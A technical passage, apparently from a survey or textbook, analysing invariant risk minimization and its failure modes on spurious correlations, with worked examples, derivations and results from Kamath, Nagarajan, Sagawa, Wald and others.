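In the earlier two-bit example, the invariant feature determined the label without error. Kamath and colleagues studied a variant in which both features are noisy. It is still small enough to solve by hand, and it shows how far IRM and its practical version can differ.

The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The invariant bit $z_{\text{inv}}$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The spurious bit $z_{\text{spu}}$ differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments. The two errors are independent. This is an abstract form of the colored-digit task, where $z_{\text{inv}}$ is the digit's shape and $z_{\text{spu}}$ is its color. The original task has $\alpha = 0.25$ and training environments with $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $\beta_e = 0.2$.

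Binary features do not meet the assumptions of the linear Gaussian theorems, which would otherwise suggest that two or three environments are enough with one spurious feature. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes normally distributed features, which binary features are not. That of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes additive noise that is independent of the invariant features, but the noise from flipping a bit depends on the feature, because $Y - z_{\text{inv}}$ is 0 or −2 when $z_{\text{inv}} = 1$, and 0 or +2 when $z_{\text{inv}} = -1$.

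### A case where IRM succeeds

Take the original values and let the loss be half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(f - Y)^2$. ERM then predicts the average label for each combination of bits in the pooled data, where the mean of $\beta_e$ is 0.15. For $z_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $z_{\text{spu}} = -1$, Bayes' rule gives the two labels these relative weights:

$$Y = +1:\; 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125, \qquad Y = -1:\; 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125$$

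The prediction is therefore

$$\frac{0.1125 - 0.2125}{0.1125 + 0.2125} = -0.3077$$

This prediction has the same sign as the color. When both bits are $+1$, the same calculation gives 0.8889, and the other two predictions are the negatives of these two. ERM therefore always predicts the class that matches the color.

IRM predicts $0.5z_{\text{inv}}$, because the average label given $z_{\text{inv}} = 1$ is $1 - 2\alpha = 0.5$ in every environment. Its loss is always 0.375, while ERM's average training loss is only about 0.22. But if $\beta_e$ changes to 0.9, ERM misclassifies 90% of examples and its loss rises to 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

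### A case where the linear version fails

The linear version of IRM, on which IRMv1 is based, checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues proved that the same predictors would pass if it checked every linear classifier. Full IRM and the linear version both give $0.5z_{\text{inv}}$ in the case above.

They differ when $\alpha = 0.1$ and the training environments have $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $\beta_e = 0.25$. The invariant bit is now the more reliable one in both environments. The table gives the predictions for $z_{\text{inv}} = 1$:

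| Predictor | Prediction, $z_{\text{spu}} = 1$ | Prediction, $z_{\text{spu}} = -1$ | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM at $\beta_e = 0.9$, but their predictions give 0.30. The ranking is the same with either value.) The linear version depends more on the spurious bit than ERM does and has a higher loss after the flip. Increasing IRMv1's penalty weight worsens the result, because the solution moves steadily from the ERM row to the linear-version row. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, also found that IRMv1 can generalize worse than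 ERM, in their case after small changes to the optimal regressor.

The first three predictors always choose the class that $z_{\text{inv}}$ indicates, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. Their confidence goes wrong, and a test that measured only accuracy would miss this.

### Why the linear version accepts a spurious predictor

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$, which are the correlations of the two bits with the label. For the predictor $w_{\text{inv}}z_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}z_{\text{spu}}$, the gradient in environment $e$ is zero if

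$$w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + 2ab_e\,w_{\text{inv}}w_{\text{spu}} = a\,w_{\text{inv}} + b_e\,w_{\text{spu}}$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves

$$2a\,w_{\text{inv}}w_{\text{spu}} = w_{\text{spu}}$$

If $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$, then $w_{\text{inv}}$ is either 0 or $a$, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant one. Otherwise,

$$w_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

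These extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, so $\alpha$ must be below 0.146 or above 0.854. There are none at $\alpha = 0.25$, which is why the linear version succeeded. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, and the positive sign gives the predictor in the table. The problem arises when the invariant feature is very informative. With the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure for $\alpha$ below 0.077.

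Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions, because they do not depend on $b_e$ and so satisfy the constraint for every $\beta_e$. The solution in the table has loss $0.25 - 0.165b_e$, which is below the invariant predictor's 0.18 whenever $\beta_e$ is less than about 0.29. The linear version therefore selects this solution for any number of training environments, provided their average $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29.

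When both bits are $+1$, the misleading predictor outputs 0.956, while the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When $z_{\text{spu}}$ is $-1$ instead, it outputs 0.294, and the averages are 0.385 and 0.500. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low. Scaling all predictions down would reduce the first error but increase the second. The two effects cancel exactly in each environment, so the gradient is zero despite these errors. Full IRM checks each predicted value separately, so it rejects this predictor.

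Arjovsky and colleagues chose the weaker check because a more direct penalty, the distance between the best classifiers in different environments, was discontinuous at the invariant solution in their example and also approached zero far from it. They rearranged the equations to get a smooth penalty that gradient descent could follow.

### Invariant predictors can have different losses

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a second model with a binary label and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Each feature is therefore invariant on its own, but the relation between the label and the pair changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

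An environment parameter $\theta_e$, between −1/6 and 1/3, controls how often $X_2$ is zero and so carries no information about the label. The losses are

$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$$

If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses $X_2$. In new environments where $\theta_e$ approaches 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero. The predictor based on $X_1$ has a lower worst-case loss. More training environments of the same kind would not help, because both predictors are invariant.

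Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the label and the representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would make the losses equal. But no representation can meet this requirement if the proportion of positive labels varies between environments. The right kind of invariance depends on which changes the user expects.

### Exact invariance and finite samples

With finite data, the measured error rates differ slightly between environments even for a truly invariant feature. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments where $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then change $\alpha$ to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and make similarly small changes to $\beta_e$. Deviations of this size are ordinary because the standard error of an estimate of $\alpha$ from 7,500 examples is 0.005.

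The best weight on $z_{\text{inv}}$ alone is now 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498 in the three environments. No nonzero weight is optimal in all of them, and the linear version of IRM returns the zero predictor. With a moderate penalty weight, IRMv1 still gives nearly the same predictor as on the exact distributions, but above a certain penalty weight the predictor suddenly drops to zero.

A weak penalty may leave the spurious feature in place, but a very strong one can remove the invariant feature as well. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising the penalty weight gradually as the sample grows. They also propose allowing the classifier in full IRM to be slightly worse than the best one in each environment, but leave open how to implement this.

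### Is the relaxation or the principle at fault?

IRM's principle may be sound, with only its linear approximation to blame for the failure at $\alpha = 0.1$. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* supports this view with a stronger penalty, CLOvE. A predictor is calibrated if, among all examples that receive a given prediction, the average label equals that prediction. CLOvE compares the errors of examples with similar confidence, so errors at different confidence levels cannot cancel as they do in IRMv1. In the two-bit failure case, only the invariant predictor and the constant one have zero CLOvE penalty.

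Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, also attribute the failure to the relaxation. No IRMv1 penalty weight can recover the invariant predictor here, they note, because the misleading predictor also has zero penalty and has a lower training loss. They add V-REx's penalty on the variance of risk across environments, and proved that the two constraints together leave exactly the predictors that are invariant under full IRM, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The added penalty separates the two predictors in the table because the misleading one has different losses in the two environments, 0.15 and 0.17, while the invariant one has a loss of 0.18 in both. The difference is small, so the variance penalty needs a weight of about 300 before the invariant predictor has the better objective.

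Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, disagree and say the flaw is in IRM's formulation. Full IRM requires the average label for each output to equal a fixed function of that output, so the averages must match across environments. When the classifier is restricted to a smaller class, the constraint instead equates two averages that can both change with the environment. They argue that adding a limited set of nonlinear functions does not solve this.

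Huh and Baidya's objection is overstated for the two-bit model. The misleading predictor's outputs have only two distinct magnitudes, 0.956 and 0.294. Suppose the check also tested whether adding a small multiple of $f^3$ to the predictions would lower the loss. To pass, the predictor's two errors would have to cancel both when weighted by $f$ and when weighted by $f^3$. This is impossible unless each error is zero, so the extra test excludes the predictor. The objection is stronger for a network with many possible outputs, which might need many such tests.

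An alternative is to require $\mathbb{E}[f(X)Y]$ to be equal across environments. In the two-bit model this average is $a\,w_{\text{inv}} + b_e\,w_{\text{spu}}$, so equality across two environments with different $b_e$ forces $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. The constraint is linear in the weights and has no misleading solutions, but it assumes that the distributions of the label and the invariant features stay fixed. In tests on colored digits with $\alpha = 0.1$, this method and IRMv1 had similar accuracy (90% and 91%), but this method had a much lower test loss (0.29 versus 0.47).

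On the model with $X_1$ and $X_2$, a calibration penalty accepts both rules, so it can lead to the same wrong choice as full IRM. V-REx and Huh and Baidya's constraint both reject $0.3X_2$, because that rule's loss and its average product with the label depend on $\theta_e$. But they would also reject the correct rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in the three-equation example, where the noise level differs between environments.

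A stronger penalty does not necessarily help. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that a low enough training loss forces IRMv1's penalty to be small, even for a predictor that relies on spurious features. Their method squares each example's gradient before averaging, so positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. A version that also penalizes differences in this average between environments raised accuracy on colored digits from 64.7% to 68.1%.

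In the two-bit failure case, however, their basic penalty is 0.23 in both environments for the invariant predictor, because label noise alone produces large individual gradients. For the misleading predictor, it is 0.09 in one environment and 0.11 in the other. The term for differences between environments would need a weight of about 3,000 to reverse this order, so at ordinary weights the new penalty still favors the misleading predictor.

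## Finite data and gradient training

Most of the theorems so far describe the solutions of an objective, usually with unlimited data. But when the invariant features determine the label, many classifiers reach zero training error, and which one training returns depends on the sample and the optimizer. Trained classifiers often rely on spurious features even when the invariant features are sufficient.

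Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used deliberately easy tasks to study why classifiers rely on spurious features. The invariant features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature has its own input column, takes only two values in training, and is independent of the invariant features given the label. Each of these conditions removes a known reason for ERM to fail. Linear classifiers still learned to use the spurious feature, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms, geometric skew and statistical skew.

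### Geometric skew

The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

In the noiseless two-bit example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. The result changes when some examples lie closer to the boundary than others. Call the examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label the majority, and the rest the minority. Suppose that there is one invariant feature, and that its value times the label is at least 0.2 in the majority and at least 1 in the minority. With a spurious feature of $\pm1$, the closest examples in the two groups impose these conditions:

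$$0.2\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1$$

Without the spurious feature, $w_{\text{inv}}$ must be 5. The smallest weight vector that meets both conditions is $w_{\text{inv}} = 1.67$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0.67$, with a length of only 1.80. This classifier makes no training errors, but after a correlation flip it misclassifies every example whose invariant feature times the label is below 0.4.

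The two groups can differ in this way even if their invariant features have the same distribution, because a larger group is more likely to contain difficult examples. If 1% of examples lie near the boundary, a majority of 990 contains about ten of them, while a minority of ten has a 90% chance of containing none. In experiments on images of digits and objects, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier using only the invariant features needed larger weights as the training set grew. They take this growth as an empirical fact and do not prove it.

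Their Theorem 1 turns the argument into bounds. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority. With $r = \lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a spurious feature of $\pm1$, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

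The upper bound has a short proof. A positive $w_{\text{spu}}$ lowers the margin of each minority example by $w_{\text{spu}}$, so the invariant weights must supply a margin of at least $1 + w_{\text{spu}}$ on those examples. Their length must therefore be at least $(1 + w_{\text{spu}})\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$. The whole weight vector cannot be longer than $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, because $w_{\text{all}}$ with no spurious weight also meets the conditions.

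As the spurious correlation in training strengthens, the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. A flip then lowers margins by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example with margin 1. When the groups are about equally large and difficult, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper bound is close to 0.

### Statistical skew

The noiseless two-bit example has no geometric skew, but gradient descent takes extremely long to discard the spurious feature. Let $p$ be the share of training examples in the majority. The majority has the margin $m_+ = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and the minority has $m_- = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, weights that start at zero, and steps small enough to treat time as continuous, gradient descent follows

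$$\frac{dm_+}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-m_+}, \qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-m_-}$$

The solutions are $m_+ = \ln(1+2pt)$ and $m_- = \ln(1+2(1-p)t)$. Half their sum is the invariant weight, and half their difference is the spurious weight. For $p = 0.9$ this gives:

| Training time $t$ | $w_{\text{inv}}$ | $w_{\text{spu}}$ | Ratio $w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
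| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight rises to $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.10$ and stays there. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing with the logarithm of time. Reaching a ratio of 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{48}$.

Gradient descent acquires the spurious weight at the start of training, when all examples have the same loss and the first step moves $w_{\text{spu}}$ in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The loss gradients then become too small to quickly change the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight. Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to every easy task without geometric skew. The spurious part of the score shrinks relative to the invariant part in proportion to $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a factor that is zero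 at $p = 0.5$ and grows with $p$.

In the two-bit example, this causes no errors while $z_{\text{spu}}$ stays at $\pm1$, but at $t = 1{,}000$ the classifier misclassifies an input if $z_{\text{spu}}$ has the wrong sign and a magnitude above 5.8.

To isolate this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

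### How a variance penalty speeds up training

The variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues, with weight $\gamma$, changes the dynamics in the two-bit example to

$$\frac{dm_+}{dt} = 2p\left(e^{-m_+} - 2\gamma m_+\right), \qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt} = 2(1-p)\left(e^{-m_-} - 2\gamma m_-\right)$$

Both margins now approach the same finite value, at which $e^{-m} = 2\gamma m$, so the spurious weight shrinks to zero exponentially fast.

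Their Theorem 5 gives an upper bound on the time that training needs to bring the weight ratio below a chosen level. For $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, the ratio is at most 0.001 by a time of about 2,600, when the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09. The bound is loose in the $\pm1$ version of the example, where solving the equations numerically gives a ratio of 0.001 after a time of about 17, when ERM's ratio is 0.40. The theorem covers only this example and only training with the variance penalty, without IRMv1's gradient penalty.

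### Fitting the minority with noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added irrelevant inputs, which the two-bit example lacks. Their input is $(Bz, y, \delta)$, where $y$ is the label, $z$ is a spurious feature that equals the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test time, and $\delta$ is normally distributed noise. The constant $B$ makes the spurious feature larger than the invariant one.

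A linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each and $B = 10$. Although one input was the label, test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. Training accuracy was 100% and the training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so the low test accuracy was not due to a poor fit to the training data.

A larger example shows why the maximum-margin classifier prefers the spurious feature. Take $B = 10$, 10,000 noise inputs and 20,000 training examples, ten of them in the minority. Using the invariant feature alone requires a weight of 1. The alternative has two parts:

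- A weight of 0.15 on the spurious input gives the majority a margin of 1.5 and the minority a margin of −1.5.
- For the noise inputs, add up the noise vectors of the ten minority examples, each multiplied by its label, and use 0.0003 times the sum as weights. A noise vector has a squared length of about 10,000, so this adds about 3 to the margin of each minority example. Its effect on the other examples is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

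All the training margins are now close to 1.5. The squared length of the weight vector is $0.15^2 + 0.009 = 0.03$, compared with 1 for the invariant rule. The maximum-margin classifier's weight vector can't be longer than this one, so its weight on the invariant feature is at most 0.18, and most of the majority's margin must come from the spurious feature. New minority examples have different noise vectors, which don't help the classifier, so it misclassifies more than half of them.

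Puli and colleagues prove this preference in their Theorem 1 when the minority is small and both $B$ and the number of noise inputs are large enough. The classifier can have fewer weights than training examples, as in both cases above.

They also prove that a classifier with *equal* margins on all training examples must ignore the spurious feature if there are more examples than inputs. If every margin equals $b$, each example gives the equation

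$$(w_y - b) + B w_z\,(y_i z_i) + w_\delta \cdot (y_i \delta_i) = 0$$

With both groups present, there are generally enough independent equations to force $w_y = b$ and set the other weights to zero. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that are lowest at one finite margin. One adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss. In the two-bit example, where the average score is zero, this added term is the same as the variance penalty. Another loss, which reduces the effect of large scores, gave near-perfect test accuracy in their linear simulation. When there are more input features than examples, many classifiers give every example the same margin, so the guarantee no longer applies.

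### Overparameterization, reweighting and subsampling

Noise is even easier to exploit in an overparameterized model, one that is larger than necessary to fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this with three kinds of features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

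The core feature is the invariant one. The attribute $a$ equals the label $y$ in majority examples and $-y$ in minority examples. Increasing the number of noise features $N$ makes the model larger. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can memorize one example with little effect on its predictions for others.

The core feature is noisy here, so a classifier that relies on it must memorize some examples from every group, whereas one that relies on a precise spurious feature must memorize only the minority. For example, suppose $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and 100 of 200,100 examples are in the minority. The core feature has the wrong sign in 15.9% of examples, so a classifier that relies on it must memorize at least about 32,000 examples, compared with 100 for one that relies on the spurious feature. Memorizing an example requires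 weight on its noise vector, so the maximum-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that under conditions like these, when at least 2,000 in 2,001 examples belong to the majority and the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, the overparameterized classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Without noise features, a classifier trained with equal total weight on each group has a worst-group error below 1/4. In the limiting case of their theorem, the balanced weights make the spurious feature uninformative, and the error is 15.9%, the same as with the core feature alone.

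A simulation with 3,000 examples, 100 core features and 100 spurious features showed the same pattern. A small model reached a worst-group error of 28.5%. Very large models had lower average error, but their worst-group error leveled off at around 55%. Larger models were no longer worse when the researchers balanced the groups or removed the signal from the spurious features.

All these models, including the large ones, used reweighting, which gives minority examples more weight in the loss. Reweighting does not help once the model can fit every training example, because the conditions that define the maximum-margin classifier contain no example weights. Reweighting can still remove statistical skew. In the two-bit example, weighting the groups equally is equivalent to setting $p = 0.5$, so the spurious weight is zero throughout training.

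Subsampling discards majority examples until all the groups are the same size, which also changes the geometry. In the case above, 200 examples would remain. A classifier that uses the core feature would have to memorize the roughly 32 examples where that feature has the wrong sign, while one that uses the spurious feature would still have to memorize 100. In a test on photographs of faces, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the data. An overparameterized network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. But Puli and colleagues note that a model can overfit a small subsample more easily.

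### Perfect training accuracy and invariance penalties

Invariance penalties can stop working for the same reason reweighting does. On separable data, scaling up a classifier's weights can make all its margins large. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to a common scale factor is $-m/(1+e^m)$ for an example with margin $m$. If every margin is 10, this derivative is about −0.0005, so IRMv1's squared penalty is almost zero whether or not the classifier uses spurious features.

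Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a much broader result. In their model, the input has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s, \sigma^2 I)$, where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are perpendicular and only $\theta$ changes between environments, within $[-1, 1]$. The two training environments have $\theta_1 = 1$ and a $\theta_2$ that is not too negative. For suitable dimensions and signal strengths, any learning rule that separates the training data with some positive margin has, with a probability of at least 99%, an error of at least 50% in the worst environment. This includes rules that are given the environment each example came from.

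The reason is easiest to see when $\theta_2 = 0$. In very high dimensions, the useful part of a learned weight vector is a combination of the training examples, $\sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the margin of example $i$ comes mostly from its own coefficient $\beta_i$, so fitting all the examples requires positive coefficients. Each positive coefficient in the first environment adds a multiple of $\mu_s$ to the weight vector. These multiples would cancel only if the first environment's coefficients summed to zero, which is impossible when they are all positive. If $\theta_2$ were strongly negative, the second environment's examples could cancel the $\mu_s$ component.

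A classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ also separates the training data in this setting, but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other separating classifiers. Wald and colleagues avoid this problem with a two-step method that does not try to fit every example. The first step uses half the data to average the label-weighted inputs in each environment. The second uses the other half to choose a combination of the two averages that gives positive examples the same average score in both environments. For instance, if $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, subtracting half the first average from the second cancels $\mu_s$ and leaves half of $\mu_c$. The invariance constraint acts on the two coefficients in this combination instead of thousands of weights, so the method cannot satisfy it by fitting noise.

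In their simulations, with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other, IRMv1, V-REx and similar methods clearly beat ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension increased, all of them reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as ERM. The two-stage method kept its worst-environment accuracy.

### Regularization in regression

Fitting the training data less closely does not always reduce reliance on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyzes linear regression with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. The target depends only on the invariant features, but the spurious features correlate with them. The paper measures reliance by replacing the invariant part of an input with that of an unrelated example,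 then calculating the covariance between the prediction and the original target.

Without the penalty, and with many more examples than inputs, this covariance is close to zero, because least squares recovers the true weights. The penalty makes it positive. Take one feature of each kind, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a true weight of 1 on the invariant feature. For an effective penalty $\tau$, the typical weights are

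$$w_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1 + \tau - 0.64}{(1+\tau)^2 - 0.64}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{0.8\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - 0.64}$$

At $\tau = 0$ these are 1 and 0, but at $\tau = 0.5$ they are 0.53 and 0.25. Spreading weight over two correlated features gives a shorter weight vector than putting it all on one. The effective penalty $\tau$ is always larger than $\lambda$, and the difference is greater when data are scarce.

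Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the $\lambda$ with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where increasing $\lambda$ makes the model rely more on the spurious features. Tuning $\lambda$ on data that resemble the training set therefore leads to a model that depends on those features. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a large model with random nonlinear features behaves like a linear model with extra regularization.

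Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite effect in overparameterized classifiers trained with reweighting, where stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error. The two results are compatible because regularization keeps those classifiers from memorizing the minority examples, while least squares in the regression model already finds the right weights given enough data.

### How much data ERM and IRM need

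In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues compare the sample sizes sufficient for ERM and for a version of IRM that caps the gradient penalty at a small threshold. They assume a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors and an optimizer that finds the best one.

When the invariant features are fully informative, both methods have the same ideal solution. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1 - \delta$, ERM needs at most

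$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is the largest possible loss. For large $\mathcal{H}$, the bound for IRM has the same form with 4 in place of 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the difference is 4%, so neither method has a clear advantage.

When the label or a confounder produces the spurious features, ERM converges to the wrong predictor no matter how much data it gets. IRM comes within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor if the number of examples grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$. Under this bound, halving the distance requires 16 times as much data. The bound holds for linear and polynomial models. A later correction fixed an error in the proof for the linear case without changing the main conclusions.

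Their experiments on colored digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, agreed with the theory. They also tested two versions beyond those described earlier, and IRM did better than ERM in both. With a confounder, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with about 70% for ERM.

### Environment diversity and sample size

The guarantee for IRM assumes that the environments differ enough. Zhou and colleagues measure this difference with a separation parameter $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight $\gamma$ above. At each value of the invariant features, they calculate the expected value of each spurious feature in each environment and find the largest difference between environments across all spurious features. The separation parameter is the root mean square of this largest difference over the values of the invariant features.

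In their regression model, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between two environments in any coordinate of $\mu^{(e)}$, the vector of multipliers that link the spurious features to the target. If a spurious feature has a multiplier of 1 in one environment and 1.5 in another, and no other multiplier changes more, $\gamma$ is 0.5.

The task is to find the $k$ invariant directions among $d$ input dimensions, which takes $k(d-k)$ numbers to specify. Theorem 4.15 gives a critical number of examples per environment,

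$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Below half this number, every method has a large error in the worst case. Above twice this number, some method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$. The $\gamma^2$ appears because sampling error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples.

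The formula implies that making environments more diverse can help more than adding environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same, while doubling $\gamma$ reduces the total to a quarter.

A large $\gamma$ is not sufficient, because the environments must also differ in every spurious *direction*. In the earlier example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, each coordinate changes by 1, but the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same mean in both environments. Zhou and colleagues capture this with the matrix

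$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)\left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)^\top$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top\mathcal{F}u$ is the total squared difference between environments along $u$. Its smallest value over all directions is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$, which is zero in the example. The theorem requires this eigenvalue to be at least a fixed multiple of $\gamma^2$. This needs at least $d-k+1$ environments, the linear count from the environment-complexity theory. The theorem also assumes that the invariance criterion worsens smoothly as a candidate moves away from the true subspace.

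### When the data suffice but the search is hard

Even with enough data, finding the invariant directions may take too long, as in the earlier two-environment example of Zhou and colleagues. They start from a single-environment problem in which a target $Y$ depends on the inputs $Z$ only through one hidden combination, $v^\top Z$, then copy it into each environment and add the spurious input. Any fast algorithm that came close to $v$ would therefore also solve the original problem.

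The exhaustive search is slow because it scores every direction on a fine grid. A direction's score increases with its predictive power and includes a penalty if its covariance with $Y$ differs between environments.

The proof assumes that no fast algorithm solves the original problem. The motivation is a well-known conjecture that no fast algorithm can find a small enough group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. But Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from existing results based on that conjecture. They also show that some apparently similar problems are easy. If the inputs and target are jointly normal and the covariance between $Z$ and $Y$ is a multiple of $v$, a fast algorithm can estimate each covariance and keep the large ones. The hardness result thus concerns a different model from the linear Gaussian one used for the critical sample size,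 and does not show that recovery is hard in the linear Gaussian model.

Fast methods can succeed when the problem has more structure. One sufficient condition is that the eigenvalues of a matrix of differences between environments clearly separate invariant directions from spurious ones. ISR-Cov uses this property.

Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with $d = 20$ inputs, $k = 4$ of them invariant, and four environments. Many of the spurious inputs looked nearly invariant. Exhaustive search reached a given selection accuracy, the share of the true invariant inputs among the four selected, with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method in the comparison. They then varied one factor at a time:

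| Change | Selection accuracy before | Selection accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant inputs from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Selecting four of the 20 inputs at random would also give an accuracy of 0.20, so the method learned essentially nothing at $\gamma = 0.1$. According to the formula for $n^*$, raising $\gamma$ sixfold has the same effect as collecting 36 times as many examples, but the sample in the second row is only ten times as large. The rows therefore do not show that diversity matters more than sample size.

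These simulations illustrate the theory but do not test it directly. The condition on $\mathcal{F}$ would require 17 environments here, and the simulated data do not implement the construction from the hardness proof. Exhaustive search is also practical at this size, since there are only 4,845 ways to choose four inputs from 20. Choosing 20 from 100 would require comparing about $5 \times 10^{20}$ subsets.

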